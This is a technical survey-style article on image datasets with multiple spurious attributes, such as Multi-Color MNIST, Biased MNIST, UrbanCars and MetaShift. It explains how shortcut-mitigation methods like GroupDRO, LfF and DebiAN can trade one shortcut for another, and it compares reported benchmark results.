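# Benchmarks with several spurious attributes for testing shortcut mitigation

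## Spurious attributes, groups and tests with a single attribute

Image classifiers learn from labelled examples, and in most collections of photographs some property of the picture correlates with the label without defining it. For example, boats appear on water and cows usually stand on grass. Such a property is called a *spurious attribute*. A classifier that has learned to use it follows a *shortcut*, a decision rule that works on the training images and fails when the correlation changes. For years, researchers tested their many remedies mostly on datasets with exactly one spurious attribute. Since 2021, several teams have built datasets with more than one, including multi-colour MNIST, UrbanCars and MultiCelebA, arguing that real photographs rarely contain only one misleading cue.

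In the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) treat spurious correlations as a property of the data and shortcuts as a property of the model. Some spurious correlations exist in the world (waterbirds do live near water), while others come from how people collected the images, as when one photographer's signature appears only on pictures of one class. What counts as spurious depends on the task. If the aim were to recognise habitats, the bird would be the misleading cue. The more worrying cases are in medicine, such as pneumonia models that depend on marks identifying the hospital.

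### How ordinary training comes to use a background

The standard example is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have an ocean or lake background, and 95% of the landbirds have a forest background.

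Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization or ERM, looks for the classifier *f* with the lowest average loss over the *n* training images:

(1/*n*) Σᵢ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is an image, *y*ᵢ is its label and ℓ is a penalty for a wrong or uncertain prediction. The average gives every image the same weight. A rule that ignores the bird and predicts "waterbird" if the background is water and "landbird" otherwise is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, so the 240 exceptions have only 5% of the weight.

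A rule based on the bird itself would be more accurate still, since the bird always determines the label. The existence of a simple shortcut therefore does not explain why networks learn it. Much of the reason is that the shortcut is easier to learn. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained networks on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit has a usual colour. When 99% of the training images had the usual colour, a network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on a test set where colour and digit are unrelated, against 96.4% for a network trained without the correlation. When colour was the label and the digit was the spurious attribute, accuracy was 99.97%. Colour is easier to learn than shape, so the correlation does harm only when colour is the spurious attribute. The loss on images in the usual colour drops quickly to zero, while the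 loss on the exceptions first rises and begins to fall only afterwards, which fits this explanation.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) describes an artificial problem in which each input has a core feature that correlates perfectly with the label, a spurious feature with a correlation of 0.8, and 1,200 features of pure noise. The spurious feature was scaled up fourfold, which makes it faster to learn. The ERM classifier used the spurious feature to separate the majority of each class and memorised the exceptions, where that feature disagrees with the label, by their noise. Memorising brings the training error to zero but doesn't help on new examples. Sagawa and colleagues found a corresponding pattern on Waterbirds, where ERM fitted the training images perfectly but scored 97.3% on average at test time and 60.0% on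 the worst combination of bird and background.

However, the network does learn about birds. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested an ERM model that had 73.8% accuracy on its worst combination. When the same birds were shown against plain grey, it scored 93.7%. Even a model whose training set had no exceptions went from 38.4% to 94%. This suggests that the network has the features for recognising the bird, but its final layer gives too much weight to the background.

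### Groups and the scores computed from them

A *group* is the set of images that share a label and a value of the spurious attribute. Waterbirds has four groups. An image is *aligned* if its spurious attribute has the usual value for its class, and *conflicting* otherwise. Papers also call aligned images "bias-aligned" or "bias-guiding". The table combines the training counts in *ExMap* (2024) with the ERM accuracies that Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues measured in *Just Train Twice* (2021).

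| Group | Status | Training images | ERM test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | aligned | 3,498 | 99.3% |
| Waterbird on water | aligned | 1,057 | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water | conflicting | 184 | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | conflicting | 56 | 72.6% |

(Idrissi and colleagues and Kirichenko and colleagues both print these counts with land and water exchanged, which makes waterbirds look like the larger class. They are 23% of the training images.)

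These four accuracies can be summarized in three scores. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest of them, 72.6%. *In-distribution accuracy* weights each group by its share of the training set and comes to 97.3%. *Unbiased accuracy* is their unweighted average, 85.4%. Reporting only in-distribution accuracy hides the problem almost completely.

Worst-group accuracy is itself very sensitive to tuning. Sagawa and colleagues, who trained to convergence with default settings, report 60.0% for ERM on Waterbirds. Liu and colleagues report 72.6%. Idrissi and colleagues report 85.5%, having tried 50 combinations of settings and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Since results for ERM, the baseline without shortcut mitigation, vary by about 25 points, a difference of two or three points between mitigation methods in different papers means little.

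CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, is the usual test on real photographs. The label is blond or not blond, and the spurious attribute is gender. In the training set, 24.2% of women and 2.0% of men are blond. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, and Liu and colleagues found that ERM scored 47.2% on this group, against 95.6% on average. In CelebA, the attribute value most common in a class is not always the one correlated with that class. *Improving Robustness to Multiple Spurious Correlations by Multi-Objective Optimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) calls an image "guiding" if its attribute has the most common value in its class. Women outnumber men among people who are not blond, by 71,629 to 66,874, so by this definition "woman" would be the aligned value for both hair colours. But ERM scored higher on men who are not blond (99.3%) than on women who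 are not blond (95.1%), which fits the correlation between being a woman and being blond. The most common value and the correlated value are the same in datasets such as Waterbirds, whose makers set each class to 95% aligned.

Experimenters can vary the strength of the correlation in Colored MNIST. When Nam and colleagues raised the share of aligned training images from 95% to 99.5%, the unbiased accuracy of ERM fell from 77.6% to 35.3%.

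### The standard remedies

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, the paper that introduced UrbanCars, sort the remedies by the information about the shortcut that each one requires. Four of those that recur on the newer datasets need *shortcut labels*, annotations that give the value of the spurious attribute for individual images:

- **GroupDRO** minimizes the loss of the worst group in place of the average loss. Sagawa and colleagues found that it needs strong regularization or early stopping, because a network that fits every training image perfectly already has almost no loss in any group.
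- **SUBG** discards images at random until every group is as small as the smallest, then trains with ERM. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) gives the formal definition; on Waterbirds the procedure keeps 224 images out of 4,795.
- **Domain-independent training (DI)**, from Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, trains a separate classification layer for each value of the attribute on top of shared features. At test time it adds up the scores of these layers.
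- **Last-layer retraining (DFR)**, the proposal of Kirichenko and colleagues, keeps the features of an ERM model and retrains only the final layer on a small set with equal numbers from every group.

Because shortcut labels are expensive, a second family works with guessed ones:

- **LfF** (Learning from Failure) trains two networks side by side. A special loss pushes one of them towards the easy images and so towards the shortcut, and the other gives more weight to the images on which its biased partner has the larger loss.
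- **JTT** (Just Train Twice) trains an ERM model briefly, collects the training images that it misclassifies, and trains a second model on data in which those images appear many times over.
- **EIIL**, by Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, starts from a finished ERM model and splits the training images into two sets between which the relation of that model's features to the labels differs most. GroupDRO or a similar method then treats the two sets as if they were known groups.

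JTT and LfF train without group labels, but Liu and colleagues still used group labels on a validation set to choose settings by worst-group accuracy, which reduces the saving in labels. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5% for JTT and from 78.0% to 44.1% for LfF.

A third family, *targeted augmentation*, alters the misleading cue in the training images so that it no longer predicts the label, for instance by putting the object on other backgrounds. This requires knowing what type of shortcut to expect, but not labelling its value in each image. A recent example is AutoBackSwap, from *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), which learns to separate bird from background on Waterbirds with 287 hand-labelled masks.

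By 2022, the best of these remedies performed about as well on Waterbirds as plain ERM trained on data without the spurious correlation. Kirichenko and colleagues list worst-group accuracies of 74.9% for ERM, 89.1% for SUBG, 91.4% for GroupDRO and 92.9% for DFR, compared with 91.9% for ERM when the training set lacks the correlation. Single-attribute tests are still in use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses harder variants of Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA. Most of the older methods lose accuracy when the mix of species within the smallest Waterbirds group changes between training and test.

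### How groups shrink as attributes multiply

Suppose an image has *k* spurious attributes with two values each, every one of them aligned in 95% of the images, and suppose that within a class they vary independently. The share of images that conflict with all of them is then 0.05^*k*. With two classes there are 2^(*k*+1) groups. For a training set of 8,000 images, half in each class, the numbers are these:

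| Spurious attributes (*k*) | Groups | Images conflicting with every attribute | Images left after SUBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 400 | 800 |
| 2 | 8 | 20 | 80 |
| 3 | 16 | 1 | none |

The last column follows from the one before it. With two attributes, the 20 images that conflict with both are split evenly between the classes, so SUBG cuts all eight groups to 10 images each. With three attributes, only one image conflicts with all of them, so the matching group in the other class is empty. Methods that balance or reweight groups cannot use an empty group, and very small groups are easy to memorise. If Waterbirds had a second spurious attribute of the same strength, about three of its 56 waterbirds on land would conflict with both attributes.

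UrbanCars follows this scheme with *k* = 2. The task is to tell urban cars from country cars, and the background and an object beside the car are each aligned with the class in 95% of training images. Both attributes are aligned in 90.25% of the training set, only the background conflicts in 4.75%, only the object conflicts in 4.75%, and both conflict in 0.25%.

One way to ease the shortage is to group images by alignment alone. Kim and colleagues combine images from all classes that align with the same attributes and conflict with the same others, which halves the number of groups in a two-class task to 2^*k*. Another way is to use more images. Sagawa and colleagues ran GroupDRO on CelebA with 64 groups, formed from five attributes and the label, and still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when they supplied gender alone and 37.8% for ERM.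 This suggests that GroupDRO can still help when some groups are superfluous, but it is weak evidence about competing shortcuts, because four of the five attributes were distractors such as eyeglasses and the fifth, lipstick, was a proxy for gender.

### Why one attribute cannot reveal a trade

A mitigation method may reduce a model's reliance on one shortcut and increase its reliance on another. Li and colleagues call this a Whac-A-Mole game. The arithmetic above shows how it can happen.

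In the 8,000 images with two attributes, background and object, the background conflicts with the label in 400, and the object is still aligned in 380 of those. If the 400 images get 19 times their normal weight, they count as much as the other 7,600. A rule based on the background is then right half the time, so it is no longer useful. A rule based on the object is still right 95% of the time and becomes the best available shortcut. GroupDRO and SUBG shift the weights in this direction if they have labels for the background only. JTT does too if its first model relied mainly on the background.

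The usual score would count the outcome as a success. In the extreme case, the classifier has stopped using the background but ignores the car and relies entirely on the object. Someone who knows only about the background would divide the test images into four groups by label and background. If the test images have the same correlations as the training images, the object is aligned with the label in 95% of each group, so worst-group accuracy is 95%. A classifier that relied entirely on the background would score zero. The failure shows up only when the images are divided into all eight groups by label, background and object. Accuracy is then 100% in the four groups where the object is aligned with the label and 0% in the four where it conflicts.

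Waterbirds can't test whether a mitigation method makes a classifier replace one planted shortcut with another, because the background is the only spurious cue planted in the dataset. A high score could come from a method that works on any shortcut, or from one that would have shifted the classifier's reliance to a second cue if the dataset had one.

Worst-group accuracy over all eight groups is an improvement, but it is still a single number, usually the accuracy on the group in which both attributes conflict with the label. Readers cannot tell from it which shortcut remains, so Li and colleagues report a separate gap for each attribute on UrbanCars.

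### What "multiple" means in different datasets

Papers describe quite different datasets as having multiple shortcuts or biases, and the reasoning about trades applies fully to only some of them.

UrbanCars and multi-colour MNIST have several independent spurious attributes. In UrbanCars these are the background and the object beside the car, and in multi-colour MNIST they are two colours in different parts of the picture. The strength of each correlation is set separately, so the group sizes follow from the formula, and an experimenter can observe a model's reliance on one attribute rise as its reliance on the other falls.

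Spawrious contains images of dogs of different breeds, and its only spurious attribute is the background, which takes several values. According to *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, one version gives each breed a dominant background and a shared one in the ratio nine to one, and another assigns two backgrounds to each breed in equal parts and swaps the assignments at test time. A classifier can learn many false associations from these images, but all of them involve the background, so a method that made the classifier ignore backgrounds would remove them all. Spawrious therefore cannot be used to test whether a method reduces reliance on one type of cue while increasing reliance on another.

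MetaShift and MultiCelebA consist of natural photographs with several entangled annotations. MetaShift sorts photographs by the objects and settings in them, and one photograph can fall into several categories. MultiCelebA uses CelebA portraits; in one of its tasks, the label is high cheekbones and the spurious attributes are gender and age. Nobody set these attributes to vary independently, so the product 0.05^*k* no longer gives the size of the group in which all *k* attributes conflict with the label, and researchers have to count the images in each group. If two attributes tend to conflict with the label in the same images, this group grows, up to 5% of the data when each attribute is 95% aligned with the label. At that limit, the two cues always occur together, so no score computed on these images can show which one the classifier uses.

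## Digits with several colour and texture cues (2021–2022)

*An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) introduced Biased MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with seven spurious attributes. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (Li, Hoogs and Xu, 2022) introduced Multi-Color MNIST, in which the left and right halves of the background have separate colours, each correlated with the digit. LfF had the best score of eight methods on Biased MNIST but the worst of five on Multi-Color MNIST.

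### Multi-Color MNIST

The task is to name the digit. In the main version, the left half of the background has the digit's usual left colour in 99% of training images, and the right half has its usual right colour in 95%. Li, Hoogs and Xu chose different strengths because they expect correlations in real data to be unequal. They coloured the background rather than the digit because a slanted "1" may lie almost entirely in one half of the image.

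If the two colours vary independently, both are aligned in 94.05% of training images, only the right one conflicts in 4.95%, only the left one conflicts in 0.95%, and both conflict in 0.05%. In a training set the size of MNIST's (60,000 images), the last group has 30 images, or three per digit, and these are the only images on which neither colour helps.

The test set balances aligned and conflicting images for each colour. The paper reports accuracy in four groups, each pooling all ten digits. A classifier that followed one colour and ignored the digit would score 100% in two groups and 0% in the other two, so a classifier with an unbiased accuracy of 50% may have learned nothing about digits.

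| Method | Neither conflicts | Only right conflicts | Only left conflicts | Both conflict | Unbiased accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 100.0% | 97.1% | 27.5% | 5.2% | 57.4% |
| LfF | 99.6% | 4.7% | 98.6% | 5.1% | 52.0% |
| EIIL | 100.0% | 97.2% | 70.8% | 10.9% | 69.7% |
| PGI | 98.6% | 82.6% | 26.6% | 9.5% | 54.3% |
| DebiAN | 100.0% | 95.6% | 76.5% | 16.0% | 72.0% |

None of these methods uses shortcut labels. PGI is a variant of EIIL that trains a small network to infer the groups, and DebiAN is Li, Hoogs and Xu's own method.

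ERM relies mainly on the left colour, the stronger cue. Its accuracy is 97.1% when only the right colour misleads, but only 27.5% when only the left one does. With LfF, a misleading left colour has almost no effect, but the classifier relies on the right colour instead. When the right colour conflicts with the digit, LfF's accuracy is about 5%, below the 10% expected from random guessing, because the colour points to a wrong digit.

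### Why LfF exchanges one colour for the other

LfF assumes that the shortcut is whatever a network learns most easily. Its biased network trains with the loss (1 − *p*^γ)/γ, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct digit and γ is a constant. The gradient of this loss is the usual cross-entropy gradient multiplied by *p*^γ, so images that the network already gets right count for more than difficult ones. On Multi-Color MNIST, this leads the biased network to rely on the left colour.

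The second network therefore gives extra weight to images with a conflicting left colour. The right colour is still aligned in about 95% of these images, so it replaces the left colour as the best shortcut, as in the earlier example of the background and the object.

Li, Hoogs and Xu checked this explanation by measuring which colour cues the biased network had detected. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), they counted a test image as "predicted aligned" if the biased network's output matched the true digit, and compared these predictions with the actual alignment of each colour. Throughout training, the agreement was 100% for the left colour and 50%, which is chance, for the right colour. The biased network's training doesn't depend on the second network's outputs, so it cannot adjust when the second network starts relying on the right colour.

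A test with one colour would have missed this. When the whole background had a single colour, aligned in 99% of training images, LfF scored 67.9% on conflicting images, against 42.6% for DebiAN, 35.7% for EIIL and 5.4% for ERM. (LfF paid for this with only 52.2% on aligned images.)

The paper also varied the strength of the left correlation while keeping the right one at 95%. For ERM, the results were these:

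| Left colour aligned in training | Accuracy when only left conflicts | Accuracy when only right conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87.0% | 91.1% |
| 98% | 64.4% | 96.6% |
| 99% | 27.5% | 97.1% |
| 99.5% | 6.5% | 98.7% |

As the left colour becomes more reliable, ERM depends more on it and less on the right colour, so the two cues compete even without a mitigation method. LfF also traded reliance on one colour for reliance on the other when the left colour was at 98%, 99% and 99.5%. With both colours at 95%, its results varied greatly between runs. In two of three runs, its biased network learned the right colour first and both colours later. In the third, it learned mainly the left colour.

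### DebiAN

DebiAN tries to avoid this failure by looking for shortcuts in the classifier that it is correcting. It trains two networks in turn, a *discoverer* and a *classifier*. For the images of one digit, the discoverer estimates the probability that each image belongs to one of two groups. Its loss is

−log |*P*₊ − *P*₋|

where *P*₊ and *P*₋ are the classifier's average probabilities for the correct digit in the two groups. Minimizing this loss finds the split on which the classifier's performance differs most. A second penalty favours groups of equal size, because otherwise the discoverer could put every image in one group. The classifier then trains with a weight of 1 + *w* on each image, where *w* is the discoverer's probability that the image belongs to the group with worse performance. If the classifier shifts to a new shortcut, the discoverer can in principle find that one too.

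This partly works. The discoverer detected both colours with 60% to 70% accuracy at the end of the first epoch, and the classifier reached 72.0% unbiased accuracy, the highest of the five methods in the main comparison. Alternating helps a little. When Li, Hoogs and Xu ran the discoverer only once, on a classifier trained for one epoch, unbiased accuracy fell to 70.7%, and accuracy where both colours conflict fell from 16.0% to 11.5%.

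But 16.0% is close to chance, and the classifier clearly still depends on colour. One likely reason is that *w* cannot exceed 1, so DebiAN can at most double an image's weight. When a colour is aligned in 99% of images, the exceptions would need 99 times the normal weight to count as much as the rest.

The discoverer's accuracy later falls to 50% for both colours. Li, Hoogs and Xu interpret this as the classifier losing the bias, which is hard to reconcile with its score of 16.0%. Memorisation could also explain the fall. The discoverer trains on the training images, and a classifier that has memorised the exceptions is confident on all of these images, so the discoverer has no difference to find.

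### A disputed baseline

Kim and colleagues ran ERM on Multi-Color MNIST again in 2024, with the same correlations of 99% and 95%, and got an unbiased accuracy of 74.2%. They printed it beside the 72.0% for DebiAN, which they had copied from the 2022 paper along with the scores of LfF, EIIL and PGI. In their table, DebiAN is therefore worse than no mitigation at all. The other methods that they ran themselves all use labels for both colours:

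| Method | Neither conflicts | Only right conflicts | Only left conflicts | Both conflict | Unbiased accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 100.0% | 96.5% | 79.5% | 20.8% | 74.2% |
| Upsampling | 99.4% | 89.8% | 81.3% | 42.0% | 78.1% |
| Upweighting | 100.0% | 90.0% | 83.4% | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GroupDRO | 98.0% | 87.2% | 77.3% | 52.3% | 78.7% |
| Multi-objective method | 99.7% | 90.4% | 81.8% | 48.1% | 80.0% |

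The two ERM results agree on images where the left colour is aligned but differ where it conflicts. They are 79.5% and 27.5% when only the left colour conflicts, and 20.8% and 5.2% when both colours do.

The clearest difference in training is how each team chose its settings. Li, Hoogs and Xu took theirs unchanged from LfF's experiments on Colored MNIST, using the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.001, batches of 256 images and 100 epochs. Kim and colleagues searched over learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.05 and five values of weight decay. On this dataset they chose settings by unbiased accuracy on the test set, which makes the scores optimistic. For their own method, they used a learning rate of 0.02 and batches of 512. They do not give the settings for ERM, and since they exempted it from tuning on four other datasets, it is unclear whether they tuned it here. The networks may also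 differ slightly, since one paper describes a perceptron "with three hidden layers" and the other a "three-layered" one.

Batch size is an unlikely cause. DebiAN's unbiased accuracy fell slightly as batches grew, from 75.0% with batches of 32 to 72.0% with 256 and 70.1% with 512. The learning rate or the stopping point is a more likely cause, but nobody has published an experiment that would settle the question.

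With shared settings, DebiAN beat ERM by 14.6 points, but the two runs of ERM differ by 16.8. The 2024 table doesn't establish that DebiAN is worse than ERM, because nobody tuned DebiAN in the same way, but it does leave no grounds for treating the 14.6 points as a property of the method. The evidence that LfF exchanges one colour for the other is less affected by this problem, because it rests on a reversal between groups and a direct measurement of what the biased network had learned.

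Shortcut labels help most where both colours conflict, raising accuracy from 20.8% to between 37.1% and 52.3%. Where only the right colour conflicts, they lower accuracy from 96.5% to about 90% or less. Even with full labels, the best method misclassifies nearly half of the digits where both colours conflict.

### Biased MNIST and its seven attributes

Shrestha and colleagues place each digit in one cell of a three-by-three grid. Seven attributes correlate with it:

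- the background colour
- the colour of the digit
- the position of the digit in the grid
- the distracting shapes in the other cells
- the colour of those shapes
- the type of texture
- the colour of the texture

Each attribute has ten possible values, and each digit is paired with one of them. In training, each attribute takes the digit's paired value in 70% of images and one of the other nine at random in the rest. In the test set, it takes the paired value in only 10% of images, so the attribute and the digit are uncorrelated.

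The seven cues together predict the digit much better than any one of them does. Each has a correlation of 70%, compared with 95% in Waterbirds, but if they vary independently, a classifier that ignored the digit and chose the answer indicated by the largest number of cues would be right on about 98% of training images and 10% of test images.

Shrestha and colleagues compared ERM with seven mitigation methods, using the same small convolutional network for all and choosing settings by unbiased accuracy on validation data. For the five methods that need shortcut labels, they labelled one attribute at a time and averaged the results of the seven runs. ERM scored 42.0%, and all five methods with labels did worse. The best of the five scored 40.6%, and the two worst were upweighting at 30.1% and GroupDRO at 27.2%. On CelebA, where gender is the only spurious attribute, GroupDRO scored 88.5% and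 ERM 80.3% in the same comparison.

Each model's reliance on a cue was measured by the drop in accuracy from aligned to conflicting images, separately for every attribute. For upweighting and GroupDRO, the drop was small for the labelled attribute and large for the unlabelled ones. This pattern is expected if a method neutralizes only the shortcut it has labels for.

The team added attribute labels one attribute at a time, starting with the distracting shapes, which ERM relied on most. Every method that used labels still performed worse than ERM, even with all seven attributes labelled, and most got worse as labels were added. A plausible cause is that each added attribute divides the data into smaller groups. With all seven labelled, ten digits and ten values per attribute make 100 million groups, almost all of them empty.

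LfF needs no labels and scored 56.6%, well ahead of everything else. Li, Hoogs and Xu attribute the contrast with their own result to all seven attributes being equally strong, so that no single one masks the others. That can't be the whole explanation, because LfF also scored below ERM on Multi-Color MNIST when both colours were aligned in 95% of images (68.5% against 76.0%). The weaker correlations may matter more. When each cue is wrong in 30% of images, a network gains by combining several, so the images on which LfF's biased network fails probably conflict with several attributes at once. Giving those images more weight would then reduce reliance on all the cues together. The two studies also used different networks and tuning, so this remains a guess.

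Scores on "Biased MNIST" from different papers are often not comparable, because the name covers several datasets. The version in *Partition-and-Debias* (2023) also has seven attributes, but these include the size of the digit and an accompanying letter with its own colour. Other papers use the name for digits on a background of one colour. Multi-bias MNIST, a separate dataset from *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient* (2022), combines the digit with a letter, an item of clothing and a Japanese character. Its seven spurious attributes are the identities of the three added objects and the colours of all four objects.

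### FB-Biased-MNIST and later work

*BAdd* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) adds a correlated digit colour to the version with a correlated background colour. The "FB" in the new benchmark's name stands for foreground and background. Its correlations are 90%, 95% and 99%, lower than the 99% to 99.9% used with background colour alone, because two cues make the task harder.

Their method, BAdd, gives the network the spurious information during training so that the network doesn't have to learn it. A separate model extracts features *b* that encode the colours, and BAdd adds them to the main network's features *h* just before the final layer. The sum *h* + *b* is enough to classify the aligned images, so their loss stays near zero and the conflicting images determine how *h* changes. After training, the team drops *b* and fine-tunes the final layer on *h* alone. Sarridis and colleagues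 report that BAdd beat the best earlier method on FB-Biased-MNIST by 27.5 percentage points. BAdd requires labels for both colours or a model that can recognise them, so this result does not apply to unknown shortcuts, the problem that LfF and DebiAN address.

Researchers still test on Multi-Color MNIST, including in *Debiasing surgeon* (2024) and, most recently, in *Bias In, Bias Out?* by De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026). Their method, BISE, learns which neurons or filters to switch off in an ERM network, without changing its weights, to find a smaller network that depends less on the spurious attribute. An auxiliary classifier is trained to predict the attribute from the remaining features, and BISE favours selections that make this difficult while keeping the digit recognisable. On Multi-Color MNIST, BISE uses one auxiliary classifier for each colour. Across their benchmarks,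 De Moura Matos and colleagues find that the smaller networks are competitive with other methods before fine-tuning and can surpass them afterwards. BISE needs shortcut labels, but no additional data free of the correlation.

### What digits can and cannot test

With digits, an experimenter can change one correlation and hold the others fixed, as in the table of ERM results above. But both spurious attributes in Multi-Color MNIST and FB-Biased-MNIST are colours. Giving the training images random colours would neutralize both, so a method could do well on these datasets by suppressing colour in general. That would not help when a background and an object both correlate with the label. Biased MNIST is a better test in this respect because it mixes colours, textures, shapes and positions.

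Results on digits also depend on the type of network. Shrestha and colleagues found that their convolutional network hardly used the digit's position, although position was as strongly correlated with the label as the other attributes were. Accuracy differed by only 2.2 to 8.7 points between aligned and conflicting positions, depending on the method. When they added layers that supply each pixel's coordinates, the difference grew to between 11.1 and 25.6 points.

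## MetaShift and the subsets drawn from it (2022–2023)

*MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) sorts ordinary photographs with labelled objects by what appears together, whereas the makers of the digit datasets deliberately created every correlation. It contains 12,868 overlapping sets of images, each showing one class in one context, such as cats with a sofa. Other researchers have since combined a few of these sets into shortcut tests, usually for telling cats from dogs. The photographs contain many cues that could mislead a classifier, but the tests measure the effect of only one, the context.

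### From labelled photographs to distances between contexts

The photographs come from Visual Genome, a collection in which people labelled the objects in each picture. Liang and Zou used a cleaned version with 113,018 images and 1,702 types of object. For a class such as "cat", the construction has four steps:

1. Take all the cat images and form one candidate set for every other tag, such as "sofa" or "sink". Drop sets below a minimum size, for example 25 images.
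2. Measure how much every two sets *X* and *Y* overlap, by dividing the number of shared images by the size of the smaller set: |*X* ∩ *Y*| / min(|*X*|, |*Y*|). If 100 cat images show a sink, 40 show a faucet and 30 show both, the overlap is 30/40, or 0.75.
3. Draw a graph in which each set is a node and the overlap is the weight of the edge between two nodes. Drop edges with a weight below, for example, 0.1.
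4. Give each node *i* a position *x*ᵢ that minimizes Σ *A*ᵢⱼ‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖², where *A*ᵢⱼ is the edge weight. Side conditions stop all the positions from collapsing into one point. The distance *d* between two sets is the straight-line distance between their positions.

Two contexts that share no images can still be close in this graph if both overlap with the same other contexts. The distance depends only on the tags, so it does not measure how similar the images look or how strongly a context correlates with a label.

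Most of the 1,853 contexts are objects, but 37 are general settings, such as "indoor" or "rainy", and 114 are attributes of the object, such as its colour. On average, each of the 410 classes has 31.4 sets, and each set has 200.4 images. A photograph belongs to about 23 sets on average, so anyone who builds a test has to remove images that would appear in both training and test data.

### Dogs in a new context

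In their main experiment, Liang and Zou trained classifiers on 400 images of cats and dogs. The cat images always came from the sofa and bed contexts. The dog images came from one of four pairs of contexts, each pair more distant than the last from dogs with shelves. They tested every classifier on the same 129 images of dogs with shelves, a context that no training set included.

| Dog contexts in training | Distance to test set | ERM accuracy | Best other method |
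|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet, bed | 0.44 | 84.4% | 83.7% (GroupDRO) |
| Bag, box | 0.71 | 60.5% | about 62% (IRM, CDANN) |
| Bench, bike | 1.12 | 35.7% | 48.1% (CORAL) |
| Boat, surfboard | 1.43 | 24.0% | 34.1% (IRM) |

IRM, CORAL and CDANN all push a network towards features that behave alike in every training context. ERM was the most accurate method at the smallest distance, here and in three similar tasks (buses and trucks, elephants and horses, bowls and cups). No method was consistently best at large distances.

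An accuracy of 24.0% means that the classifier labelled 98 of the 129 dogs as cats. That is far worse than guessing, so the new context biased the classifier towards cats. The likely reason is that shelves, sofas and beds are found indoors, while boats and surfboards are mostly outdoors. A classifier that had learned to associate indoor scenes with cats would make this mistake.

The experiment therefore varied two things together, since increasing the distance made shelves less like the dogs' training contexts and also made being indoors a better predictor of "cat". In the nearest version, beds appear with both animals, which weakens that correlation further. The test set also has no cats, so a classifier that always answered "dog" would have scored 100%.

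### The shelf test with both animals

Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *Discover and Cure*, added cats to the test set and used all the available images from the bench and bike version:

| Set | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats with sofa | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Cats with bed | 380 | 0 | 0 |
| Dogs with bench | 145 | 0 | 0 |
| Dogs with bike | 367 | 0 | 0 |
| Cats with shelf | 0 | 34 | 201 |
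| Dogs with shelf | 0 | 47 | 259 |

Their method, DISC, uses a bank of 224 concepts, such as "bed" and "stripes", each illustrated by 200 generated pictures. It divides the training images into clusters and looks for concepts whose influence on the classifier varies between clusters, which suggests they are spurious. It then blends pictures of these concepts into images of the other class, for instance beds into images of dogs, and repeats the search as training continues.

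Worst-group accuracy was 62.1% for ERM, 64.6% for JTT, 66.0% for GroupDRO and 73.5% for DISC. The test set has only two groups, cats and dogs in the same context, so this score is the lower of the two class accuracies. ERM with ordinary data augmentation had a worst-group accuracy of 65.7% but the same average accuracy as DISC (75.5%), so DISC must have been less accurate than this baseline on the other class. DISC therefore seems to have spread the errors more evenly between cats and dogs without reducing their number.

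Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, ran this test for all four pairs of dog contexts. Their method, SupER, takes guidance from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, about which parts of a picture show the general category that both classes belong to. It then classifies from those parts alone. These are the worst-group accuracies:

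| Method | *d* = 0.44 | *d* = 0.71 | *d* = 1.12 | *d* = 1.43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 78.8% | 75.8% | 61.9% | 52.6% |
| JTT | 76.7% | 73.2% | 67.1% | 53.0% |
| LfF | 77.2% | 73.9% | 69.5% | 59.5% |
| SupER | 79.8% | 78.4% | 77.6% | 71.4% |

The ERM result for benches and bikes nearly matches that of Wu and colleagues. JTT and LfF help only when the contexts are far apart. SupER's advantage also grows with distance, but SupER uses outside knowledge from CLIP, which ERM, JTT and LfF do not use.

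The split of Wu and colleagues is the closest thing to a standard version. *HSFM* (2026) and *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) both use it with identical counts.

### Indoor cats and outdoor dogs

Liang and Zou also built a test in which the spurious attribute has two values, indoor and outdoor. In the training images, most cats are indoors and most dogs are outdoors. Each version of the training set has 1,700 images, of which 12%, 6% or 1% break this pattern. The 576 test images are balanced. ERM's worst-group accuracy was 71.5%, 70.1% and 56.2% at these three levels, and the best methods scored 75.0%, 71.5% and 62.5%.

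These differences are small in absolute terms. If the test images are split evenly, each group has 144, and the best method leads ERM by five photographs at the 12% level. The ERM baseline also differed slightly from ordinary training, because the software Liang and Zou used samples the smaller training domains more often.

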